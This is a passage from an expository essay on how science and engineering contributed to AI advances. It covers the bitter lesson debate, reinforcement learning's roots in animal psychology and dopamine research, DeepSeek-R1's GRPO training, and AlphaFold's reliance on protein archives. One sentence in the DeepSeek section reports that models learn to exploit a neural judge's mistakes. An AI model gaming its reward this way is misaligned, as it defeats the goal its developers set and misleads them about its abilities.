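The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He objected that people still contributed knowledge but had moved it elsewhere. The engineers who designed convolutional networks built in the fact that an object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture, and other people collect and label the data. Brooks also doubted that computing power would keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

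The evidence partly supports both Sutton and Brooks. The transformer's designers left out linguistic theory, as Sutton would have advised, and Kaplan's group found that the network's proportions hardly mattered. But better data measurably improved results, which supports Brooks because people decided which data to keep. An LSTM is also about as general as a transformer. It too learns from raw text and contains no more linguistics, yet it makes worse use of additional compute. Someone who believed the bitter lesson in 2016 would have known to look for a general method, but would still have had to build and compare candidates to find out which one scaled.

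The lesson is about knowledge of a subject such as chess or grammar, so it is also compatible with a useful theory of learning. Sutton is not sure that language models are an example of the lesson. In a 2025 interview, he said that they use a huge amount of computation but also depend on text that people wrote, and that systems that learn from their own experience might overtake them.

### From bigger models to longer thinking

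Developers no longer train at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A model with half as many parameters needs about half as much compute for every token it reads or writes, and if millions of people use it, this saving soon matters more than the compute used in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers now deliberately train small models for much longer than Chinchilla's ratio. According to Patel and Han, the leading models exceed it by up to 100 times. Hoffmann's formula is still useful because it shows how much higher the loss will be if a developer chooses a smaller model.

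In late 2024 the press began to report that larger training runs were giving disappointing returns. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts how OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this. GPT-4.5's reception did not refute the scaling laws, because a power law with a small exponent gives small improvements in loss for large increases in compute. Customers may not have found the improvement worth the price.

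By then companies had found other uses for compute. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers can use reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they use much more compute on each question. On mathematics benchmarks, accuracy has tended to rise by about the same amount each time the length of the reasoning doubles. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models cost much more to run.

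SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all its gains came from later training, especially reinforcement learning with more compute. According to the same article, OpenAI has since solved its pretraining problems and can scale up both kinds of training. In September 2026, Patel and Han thought the pace of pretraining was no longer the most important question for AI progress, because so many of the previous two years' gains had come from reinforcement learning.

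Hoffmann's formula has no terms for reinforcement learning or reasoning, so a developer dividing compute between these and pretraining needs new measurements. Their contributions to progress are also hard to separate. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues that pretrained models had become good enough to do this on their own, which removed an old obstacle to reinforcement learning. If so, some of the recent gains from reinforcement learning are a delayed effect of scaling up pretraining.

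## Is reinforcement learning a case of science coming first?

Reinforcement learning, the source of many recent gains in language models, draws more on older science than most of deep learning does. Training makes a program more likely to repeat actions that earn a high reward, which is a numerical score for the result. Nobody has to supply the right answer, as ImageNet's workers did for each photograph. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who developed the modern form of the method, stress this difference in an interview with Communications of the ACM. Their work drew on the psychology of animal learning, and it turned out to match methods from control theory, which had also produced a precursor of backpropagation.

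### Surprise in animal learning

The psychologist Edward Thorndike wrote in 1911 that an animal is more likely to repeat a response if satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. He called this the law of effect. *Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2019) describes it as the basic principle of the field, though psychologists have since modified the law.

Later psychologists asked when an animal learns that a cue predicts a reward or punishment. Leon Kamin found in the 1960s that it is not enough for the two to occur close together in time, which had seemed the obvious answer. After his rats had learned that one cue predicted an outcome, he presented a new cue alongside it before the same outcome, and they learned nothing about the new cue. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) credits this result, known as blocking, with establishing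 that animals learn when their predictions fail.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into a formula in 1972:

change in *V* = *αβ*(*λ* − Σ*V*)

*V* is the strength of the link between one cue and the reward, and Σ*V* is the total for all the cues present. *λ* is the total strength the reward can support, while *α* and *β* reflect how noticeable the cue and the reward are. Suppose *λ* is 1 and a light already has a strength of 1. If a tone now accompanies the light, the bracket is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the animal learns nothing about the tone. If a larger reward raises *λ* to 1.5, the bracket becomes 0.5 and learning resumes, as experiments also confirm.

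The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event, so it does not describe what happens from one moment to the next within a trial.

### Bellman's equation

In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman studied sequences of decisions in which the best choice now depends on later choices. He gave each situation, or state, a value, which is the total future reward that the best decisions would bring:

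*V*(*s*) = the largest value, over all possible actions, of [*r* + *γ* × average *V*(*s*′)]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, and the average accounts for chance. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose someone can take a reward of 7 and stop, or move, with no immediate reward, to a state that offers 10. If *γ* is 0.9, moving is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it is the better choice.

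Bellman's method, dynamic programming, typically works backwards from the final stage. It finds the best decisions exactly, but the user has to know every probability in advance, and the program has to go through every state repeatedly. Bellman called this second difficulty the "curse of dimensionality", because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them.

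### Temporal-difference learning

Harry Klopf, a physiologist working for the US Air Force, proposed in the 1970s that each neuron in the brain tries to maximise its own version of pleasure. Barto joined a project at the University of Massachusetts to find out whether this idea had merit, and Sutton, who had a degree in psychology, later joined as a graduate student. They searched the older AI literature and were surprised by how little of it concerned learning from rewards. Many researchers who thought they were studying trial and error had built programs that compared their outputs with known answers.

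Sutton developed temporal-difference (TD) learning, which corrects each prediction of future reward by using the next prediction:

error = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

new *V*(*s*) = old *V*(*s*) + step size × error

The program can therefore learn before it knows the final outcome. Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment, a pause follows, and then a monkey gets juice worth 1. Let *γ* be 1 and the step size 0.5, and let the predictions for the light and the pause start at 0. The prediction before the light stays at 0, because nothing signals that the light is coming. The errors on successive trials are:

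| Trial | When the light comes on | When the pause begins | When the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

On the first trial, the juice is a complete surprise, which raises the prediction for the pause to 0.5. On the second, the start of the pause is better than predicted, which raises the prediction for the light to 0.25. By the tenth trial, nearly all the surprise comes with the light. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error at that moment is about −1.

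TD learning closely resembles Bellman's equation, except that it uses the one outcome that happened instead of an average over all possible ones. Barto recalls that this connection surprised him, so psychology seems to have guided the invention, while control theory helped to explain it afterwards. Chris Watkins then used the connection deliberately, which makes his work a clear case of science-led invention. In Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*, he recalls wondering what a small animal could learn if it lived inside one of Bellman's problems without knowing the rules. His answer was Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from experience.

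The computing society ACM (2025) gave Barto and Sutton the 2024 Turing Award. Its citation traces their work to observations from psychology and to the mathematics of Markov decision processes, the formal name for problems like Bellman's. In *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award*, the National Science Foundation, which funded Barto, describes his career as a path from basic science to AI breakthroughs. This account is close to the linear model that the agency set out in its early years, and the agency has an obvious interest in telling the story that way.

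### The same error in the brain

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that many dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like the errors in the table. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons they recorded fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one. These neurons did not respond to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. Barto points out that he and Sutton's group had developed the theory without knowing anything about how these neurons behave. Experimenters later found that stimulating dopamine neurons in rats made them learn about a cue they would otherwise have ignored because of blocking.

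Neuroscience thus gained a theory from computer science, somewhat as physics gained thermodynamics from the steam engine. But dopamine fits the theory less neatly than it first appeared to. Some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar value. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that dopamine in rats also tracks errors in predicting cues that have no value.

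Timing is another difficulty. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to associate a tone with sugar water. Mice that waited a minute between trials needed about 94 trials to learn, while mice that waited ten minutes needed about 9, so both groups took about the same total time. Standard TD models do not predict this, because the researcher is free to choose the step size. Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which each reward prompts the brain to look back for cues that came before it.

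The dispute is still open. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the backward-looking model against an experiment by Qian and colleagues, while *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* supports the TD error. Dudhabhate and Costa expect neuroscientists either to improve the TD account significantly or to abandon it. If they abandoned it, TD learning would still work in computers, but its success there would be weaker evidence that AI had found the brain's method.

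### Checkers, backgammon and elevators

An engineer, Arthur Samuel, had reached part of the same idea much earlier. His checkers program, which he described in 1959, gave each board position a score. It looked several moves ahead, then moved the current position's score closer to the scores of the positions that would probably follow. This is very close to TD learning. Samuel and Bellman were working on related methods in the same decade, but Barto has found no sign that either cited the other. Samuel's program learned to beat Samuel, though not expert players. Sutton's method improved on Samuel's, but Samuel's success shows that someone could find the central idea by trying to build a good checkers player.

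The later theory did provide guarantees. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented Q-learning as a simple, direct way to control a system whose probabilities are unknown, and pointed to a proof that it works for Markov decision problems. The proof applies to a program that stores a separate number for every action in every state and keeps trying all of those actions.

Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, far too many for such a table. Barto estimated that dynamic programming would have needed more than 1,000 years on the fastest computers of the time to go through them once. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro replaced the table with a neural network in his program TD-Gammon, which combined TD learning with backpropagation. After more than a million games against itself, it played nearly as well as the best human players. The proofs did not cover this combination, and theorists later constructed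 examples in which TD learning with a nonlinear model never settles. After TD-Gammon had succeeded, Barto explained that it concentrated its computation on positions that arise in play, and most of the 10²⁰ almost never do.

Barto's student Robert Crites applied the same approach to four elevators in a ten-storey building, a problem with more than 10²² states. He trained his controllers for four days on 60,000 hours of simulated operation, and in simulation they beat the best methods that he and Barto knew of. Barto then tried to write down the probabilities that the theory starts from, and found it too difficult. Crites had not needed them because he could run the simulator.

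### Atari and Go

In its 2015 paper on Atari video games, DeepMind combined Q-learning with a convolutional network that took the screen image as input. The same design learned 49 games and did about as well as a professional games tester, or better, on more than half of them. Two additions kept the training stable. The program stored past experience and trained on random samples of it, so successive examples were less alike. It also calculated its targets with an older copy of the network, so they did not shift with every update. Together, the additions raised the score on Breakout from about 3 to about 317. DeepMind's researchers described the first addition as biologically inspired, but they had no theorem showing that the two together would be enough.

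AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, added still more. DeepMind first trained a network to imitate human moves, improved it by having it play against itself, and trained another network to estimate who would win. The program combined these networks with a search through possible continuations, a much more elaborate version of Samuel's look-ahead. A large version ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero played better without imitating any human games.

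Both systems depend on the old theory, which defines what the networks should estimate and how to correct them, but that theory had been available for decades. ACM dates the major practical advances to the past fifteen years, after researchers combined reinforcement learning with deep learning. By the test of the missing input, the field had lacked good enough networks and enough compute.

### Reasoning models and checkable rewards

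Developers had already used reinforcement learning to train chatbots to give answers people preferred. Mathematics and programming offer a simpler reward, because a program can check the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model with such rewards, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. The model could also earn a reward for using the required format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

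The training algorithm, GRPO, takes a group of answers to the same question and gives each a score:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers. If 4 are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

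The accuracy of the first version, R1-Zero, on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers combined several answers to each question. Part of the gain came suddenly, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer after 8,200 training steps. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who thinks R1 may have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models.

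GRPO leaves out TD learning, an important part of the older theory and the one that owes most to the study of animals. The usual algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict rewards, like the "critic" that Barto and Sutton built with TD learning in 1983. GRPO uses the group average instead, so every token in an answer gets the same credit, however little it contributed. Its method of adjusting the model's probabilities still comes from theory, since ACM lists such policy-gradient methods among Barto and Sutton's contributions.

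It is uncertain how much new ability this training creates. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that it mostly selects among things the model could already do. The paper found that only a small fraction of the tokens carried the useful signal in models trained with three different algorithms. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that checkable rewards do encourage correct reasoning. If the first paper is right, there is a stronger case for crediting pretraining with part of these gains.

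### Which design choices matter?

After R1, researchers published many refinements, often with contradictory advice. One example in *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is whether to divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, the standard deviation is only about 0.24, so the one wrong answer gets an advantage of −3.87 instead of −0.94. Dividing can therefore exaggerate the importance of very easy or very hard questions, and Liu and colleagues found that skipping the division helped on easy training data. They also found that PPO's basic formula, with no critic and only two refinements, beat GRPO and a more elaborate method.

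*JustRL* (2025) simplified the training further. It trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models with the same settings throughout and matched or beat more complicated methods with half the compute. Adding some standard refinements made the results worse.

However, small comparisons like these can mislead. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight ways of training language models on school arithmetic problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO scored 38.7 per cent, the worst of the established methods, but at 7 billion it scored 85.8 per cent, the best of the five tested. Li estimates that model size changed scores by about 50 percentage points and the choice of formula by about one. Some of these differences reflect whether the model wrote its answer in the expected format, so they overstate differences in reasoning. On harder mathematics problems, five methods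 scored within 0.54 points of one another.

The largest of these studies used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, call current practice "more art than science" and fit a curve to each training run:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / [1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*]

*R* is the share of problems the model solves after compute *C*, and *R*₀ is its starting level. *A* is the ceiling *R* approaches with unlimited compute, *C*ₘ is the compute at which *R* is halfway from *R*₀ to *A*, and *B* sets how steeply *R* rises.

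Most of the refinements that Khatri and colleagues tried changed how fast a model reached its ceiling but had little effect on the ceiling. One of the largest effects came from more precise arithmetic in the last layer, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The extra precision helps because separate programs generate the answers and train the model, and rounding makes them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Removing this fix from the team's final recipe, which combined the best choices, made little difference to a model with 8 billion parameters but hurt a larger one.

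Khatri and colleagues then fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. They had chosen this curve over a power law because it fitted more reliably. The curve lets a developer abandon a poor method early, but the developer still has to start the run to find out the method's performance ceiling.

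## Does AlphaFold show accumulated science driving an AI breakthrough?

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, drew mostly on measurements from older science, rather than on equations as reinforcement learning did. Biologists had spent about fifty years collecting these measurements. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 used this data to predict many protein shapes about as accurately as a laboratory can measure them.

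A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids quickly, but finding one shape by experiment takes months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that scientists knew the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, compared with billions of known sequences.

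Around 1960 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen found that a protein's amino acid sequence should be enough to determine its shape. He unfolded an enzyme with chemicals, which stopped it working. When he removed the chemicals, the chain refolded by itself and the enzyme worked again, although nothing else in the test tube could have guided the chain. A program that starts from the sequence therefore has a definite shape to look for. This is only roughly true. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, point out that many proteins have several working shapes and that parts of others have no fixed shape.

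### What biologists had built by 2020

The Protein Data Bank, a free public archive of measured structures, opened in 1971 with seven proteins and held nearly 200,000 structures by 2022, according to the review *Protein Data Bank*. The sequence databases grew much faster. One that DeepMind assembled from public sources covers 2.2 billion protein sequences, including many from organisms in soil and seawater. Li's team built ImageNet to train vision programs, but the biologists who filled these archives mostly wanted the data for their own research.

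Biologists also had a fair test of structure predictions. In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but some probably already knew the structures they claimed to predict. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes how this problem led to CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect sequences whose structures are not yet public, teams submit predictions, and assessors score them without knowing who made them.

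The usual score, GDT, is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. If those percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is 70. Random models score around 20, and a model that scores above 95 is as good as a structure found by experiment.

Teams did poorly in the early contests, where the only reliable method was to find a related protein of known structure and copy its shape. They became better at finding distant relatives, but from the early 2000s overall progress largely stopped for more than a decade.

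### Positions that mutate together

The next advance came from comparing related proteins. Here is a made-up stretch of one protein in four species, with a letter for each amino acid:

| Species | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | G | K | L | A | E | V |
| Chicken | G | K | I | A | E | V |
| Frog | G | E | L | A | K | V |
| Yeast | G | E | I | A | K | V |

K carries a positive charge and E a negative one. When position 2 has K, position 5 has E, and when position 2 has E, position 5 has K. If the two positions touch in the folded protein, their opposite charges help hold it together. A mutation at one of them would put two like charges side by side and weaken the fold, so the mutation is more likely to survive if the other position changes too. Position 3 also varies, but independently of position 2.

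Biologists had hoped since the first CASP contests to find contacts this way, but simple correlations misled them. If A touches B and B touches C, and each pair has a correlation of 0.8, then A and C will have a correlation of about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 even if they are far apart. From about 2010, direct coupling analysis solved much of this problem by fitting all the pairs at once, which let it attribute the 0.64 to the two real contacts. The usual statistical model comes from the physics of magnets and is closely related to the Boltzmann machine.

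In 2017 researchers showed that deep networks could extract contacts from alignments even when a protein had few known relatives. At the 2018 contest, leading teams used convolutional networks to predict distances between amino acids, and the best scores on hard targets rose from around 40 to over 60. The first AlphaFold won that contest, but it produced the best model for only about a third of the targets.

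### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching the databases for related proteins and lining them up as in the table above. It also keeps a second table, the pair representation, with a list of numbers for every pair of positions. A protein of 100 amino acids has 10,000 entries. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* describes this table as generalising the older maps that recorded which positions touch.

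The two tables then pass through 48 blocks of the network, which update each table with information from the other. To update a pair, the program multiplies the numbers for the two positions in each species and adds up the results. In the real network these numbers are set during training, but suppose K and L count as 1, and E and I as −1. For positions 2 and 5, the four products are all −1 and the total is −4, a strong sign of a link. For positions 2 and 3, the total is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.

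The pair table also has to describe a structure that can exist in space. If one amino acid is 5 ångströms from a second, and the second is 4 from a third, then the first and third can be at most 9 apart. The designers arranged the updates in triangles, so the network adjusts the entry for each pair using the entries for the other two sides. This layout makes such distance limits easier to learn, although the designers did not program them in.

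Next, the structure module converts the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and repeatedly moves and rotates them. Neighbouring pieces in the chain can temporarily separate, which lets the program adjust every part of the protein at once.

The program then feeds its results back through the whole network, a step called recycling. Jumper and colleagues looked at the intermediate shapes over four passes. For some proteins the right shape appeared within the network's first few blocks, but for one difficult coronavirus protein the network kept rearranging its pieces almost to the end.

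The team trained AlphaFold on known structures from the Protein Data Bank and used a method called self-distillation. A trained network predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and the team kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, taking three-quarters of its examples from these predictions and a quarter from the Protein Data Bank.

### Which parts came from biology?

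At the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT score of 92.4 and a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's error was 2.8 ångströms. One assessor said the AlphaFold team had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas's group could check, because it had X-ray data on a protein whose structure it had failed to work out for almost a decade. Using AlphaFold 2's prediction, the group solved the structure easily.

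The designers drew on both biology and machine learning:

| Part of AlphaFold 2 | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|
| Alignment of related sequences | Evolutionary biology |
| Table of pairs | Co-evolution analysis |
| Triangle updates | Geometry |
| Amino acids as rigid pieces | Chemistry of the protein backbone |
| Attention | Machine translation |
| Filling in hidden letters of the alignment | Language models such as BERT |
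| Recycling | Computer vision |
| Self-distillation | Image recognition |

In ablations, Jumper and colleagues found that many parts contributed, with no single part standing out as decisive. The commentary *Starting at Go* notes that these contributions largely add up to the whole. Some choices clearly came from trial and error. The team developed one kind of triangle update to replace another because it needed less computation, found that either alone was enough for high accuracy, and kept both because the combination did better. At the contest they also ran part of the network several times on different samples of the alignment, but later learned that this hardly mattered and that the program ran eight times faster without it.

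AlphaFold relied heavily on evolutionary data for some proteins. Its accuracy dropped sharply when a protein had fewer than about 30 known relatives, though having more than about 100 brought little further gain. Removing either of two large databases of environmental sequences lowered the average GDT score by less than a point, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, mainly because a few proteins lost more than 20.

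AlphaFold 2 is more science-led than AlexNet or the transformer. Its designers deliberately used co-evolution, which explains why certain positions in a protein mutate together, and the system's lower accuracy on proteins with few known relatives suggests that they needed it. But their rivals in 2020 had the same archive and also knew about co-evolution, and the best of them had almost three times the error. By the test of the missing input, the field by then lacked a better network. Lupas and colleagues suspect that training the whole system at once, from sequence to shape, worked partly because it removed human bias.

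### Physics lost the contest

Scientists also had a more fundamental theory: physicists know the forces between atoms, so in principle a computer can simulate a protein chain until it folds. Jumper and colleagues give three reasons why this is hard even for medium-sized proteins: the simulations need too much computing, the models of the forces are not accurate enough, and a protein's stability depends on its surroundings. In the first CASP contest, adjusting predicted structures to lower their calculated energy seemed only to make them worse. Later physics-based methods had some impressive successes with small proteins but did not scale to larger ones.

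AlphaFold 2 uses a physical model of forces only at the end, to fix impossible bond angles and similar flaws. This step does not make the predictions more accurate. The network also places hydrogen bonds correctly without a formula for them.

AlphaFold may have learned some physics from the data. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, researchers gave the network finished candidate structures with no evolutionary information, and it picked out the good ones better than any of the specialised programs in the 2020 contest. This suggests that the alignment of related sequences helps the network find roughly the right shape, but that the network can judge the details without it.

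AlphaFold's results on proteins that switch between two quite different shapes are evidence that it has not learned the physics of folding in depth. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reviews a test of 92 such proteins whose alternative shapes were in the training data. In about 300,000 predictions, AlphaFold methods found the alternative shape for only 35 per cent of these proteins. They also found it for one of seven proteins whose alternative shapes were not in the training data. AlphaFold 2's predictions sometimes contradicted strong co-evolution signals in its input, which suggests that it had memorised structures.

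A correct prediction also doesn't explain how a protein chain reaches its final shape. Lupas and colleagues think it is a matter of semantics whether a solution requires understanding. That view is reasonable for a biologist who needs the structure, but the distinction matters for deciding what sort of science AlphaFold depended on. That science consisted mainly of measurements, a blind test and one statistical insight, and the basic theory of folding contributed little.

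### AlphaFold 3 and protein language models

Even some of the built-in biology proved unnecessary. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model that also handles DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. *Analysing protein complexes in plant science* reports that AlphaFold 3 processes the alignment in only four blocks. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* explains that it also drops the rigid pieces and the penalties for breaking chemical rules. Instead, it starts with atoms in random positions and gradually removes the randomness. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found it modestly better than AlphaFold 2 overall. This fits Sutton's bitter lesson, since a more general method replaced some hand-built chemistry.

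Protein language models go further and predict structures without the alignment. They train on individual sequences, much as BERT trains on sentences. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, trained one called ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences and built a structure predictor, ESMFold2, around it. But the sequences are a record of evolution, so these models mostly move the use of evolutionary data from prediction to training. The review *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* still recommends AlphaFold 2 and a carefully made alignment for individual proteins, and language models for proteins without known relatives.

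General-purpose AI systems have recently begun designing proteins and predicting their structures. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by the company's models bind to five different targets. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that coding agents predict structures reasonably well when they can search sequence and structure databases, but much less accurately otherwise. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, suspects that such models rely heavily on what they remember from training.

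### How much of the archive was needed?

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 132,000 distinct protein chains but did not release the training code. In *OpenFold* (2024), Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues rebuilt the system, matched its accuracy, and then retrained it on less data. They scored its predictions from 0 to 1 on how well the distances between nearby parts of the protein matched the real ones.

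OpenFold's score peaked at 0.83 when it was trained on all the data. It passed 0.81 with 10,000 randomly chosen protein chains, 7.6 per cent of the total. With only 1,000 chains it reached 0.64, slightly above the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 at the 2018 contest. The comparison with AlphaFold favours OpenFold, because OpenFold was tested on recent additions to the archive, and *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that these are easier on average than contest targets.

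Ahdritz and colleagues also removed whole families of shapes from the training data. Most proteins contain coils called helices, flat arrangements called sheets, or both. A network trained almost entirely on helices, or almost entirely on sheets, still scored above 0.7 on proteins containing both. Variety mattered more than quantity, since training on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the known fold types gave worse results than training on 5,000 chains chosen at random.

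These results suggest that a much smaller archive could have supported much of the breakthrough at far lower cost. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* estimates that determining a structure cost about $70,000 with efficient methods, and that redoing the nearly 90,000 structures then in the archive would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. *RCSB Protein Data Bank* gives a later replacement cost of more than $13 billion. At $70,000 each, 10,000 structures would cost $700 million. *Structural biology data archiving* cites an estimate that storing a structure costs about 1 per cent as much as determining it.

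But the random sample of 10,000 could be drawn only because the full archive existed, and the small training sets inherited its variety. OpenFold still used the huge sequence databases, and DeepMind had developed the design using all the available data. The briefly trained networks had not learned rarer structural features or finer physical details, so the rest of the archive was useful even where it hardly changed the score.

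### Molecules without such an archive

RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, also folds into complicated shapes, but the Protein Data Bank held only 1,664 RNA structures when Ahdritz and colleagues counted them. In the 2024 CASP contest, deep learning predicted RNA structures no better than older methods did, and almost all predictions were poor unless a related structure was available to copy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the shortage of data is probably the main reason, though RNA may also be harder to predict. The most successful team combined a physical method with AlphaFold 3.

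Knowledge of chemistry can partly make up for missing data. *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构* (Zhang, 2026) describes RNAbpFlow, a program that predicts an RNA's 3D structure from its sequence and information about which of its units pair up, without an evolutionary database. In a blind test, it found the right structure for 12 of 14 RNA molecules, while AlphaFold 3 found 8. Programs with plenty of evolutionary data still do better on larger and more complicated RNA.

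Antibodies and their targets lack a different input, a long shared history of matching mutations, because an animal's immune system makes new antibodies within weeks of an infection. In 2024 the best team added a traditional physical method to AlphaFold, and its scores were still poor on three of the eight targets. By November 2026 a Chinese team had taken first place for antibody-target complexes at the next contest, as Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. The team used additional evolutionary information and combined several prediction programs. Its ranking does not show how closely the predictions matched experiment, and CASP's organisers had called these complexes a major failure area for deep learning when they requested test cases.

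For drug design, chemists also need to know how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. The 2024 predictions ranked molecules by binding strength only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.42, and giving the teams the true structures did not help. A British project called OpenBind plans to measure 500,000 combinations of proteins and drug-like molecules within five years to give developers more training data.

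## When has theory improved deep learning in advance?

AlphaFold's designers drew on old measurements and an insight about evolution, but they mostly learned which network worked by building it. In a few other cases, researchers derived a method on paper before engineers adopted it. The simplest example is a method for choosing a network's random starting weights.

### How large should the starting weights be?

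If all the weights in a layer started at the same value, its units would compute the same thing and receive the same updates. Developers therefore start with random weights and have to decide how large to make them.

Suppose each unit adds up *n* inputs, each multiplied by a random weight with mean 0 and variance *v*. The terms have random signs, so they partly cancel, and their variances add up:

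variance of the sum = *n* × *v* × mean square of the inputs

A rectified unit then replaces the negative sums with zero, which halves the mean square. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean square of the signal by *nv*/2, and the signal keeps its size only if:

*v* = 2/*n*

The table shows what happens to a signal of size 1 when every unit has 512 inputs.

| Standard deviation of the weights | Signal after 10 layers | Signal after 30 layers |
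|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00000001 | about 10⁻²⁴ |
| 0.044 (*v* = 1/*n*) | 0.03 | 0.00003 |
| 0.0625 (*v* = 2/*n*) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 110 | 1.3 million |

Gradients in the backward pass shrink or grow in much the same way, so with badly chosen initial weights the early layers hardly learn or training diverges.

Radford Neal introduced the 1/*n* version of the rule in work on Bayesian neural networks, according to Hayou (2025) in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio derived a compromise between the forward and backward passes, with a variance of 2 divided by the total number of a layer's inputs and outputs. Kaiming He and his colleagues added the correction for rectified units in 2015. Their 30-layer network trained with the correction and did not train with Glorot and Bengio's rule, as the table would suggest. But the calculation showed only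 that a deep network could train, and the 30-layer network was less accurate than their 14-layer one.

This is a clear case of theory guiding practice, and it helped make pretraining with Boltzmann machines unnecessary. But the rule describes the network only before its first update.

### Step sizes for wider networks

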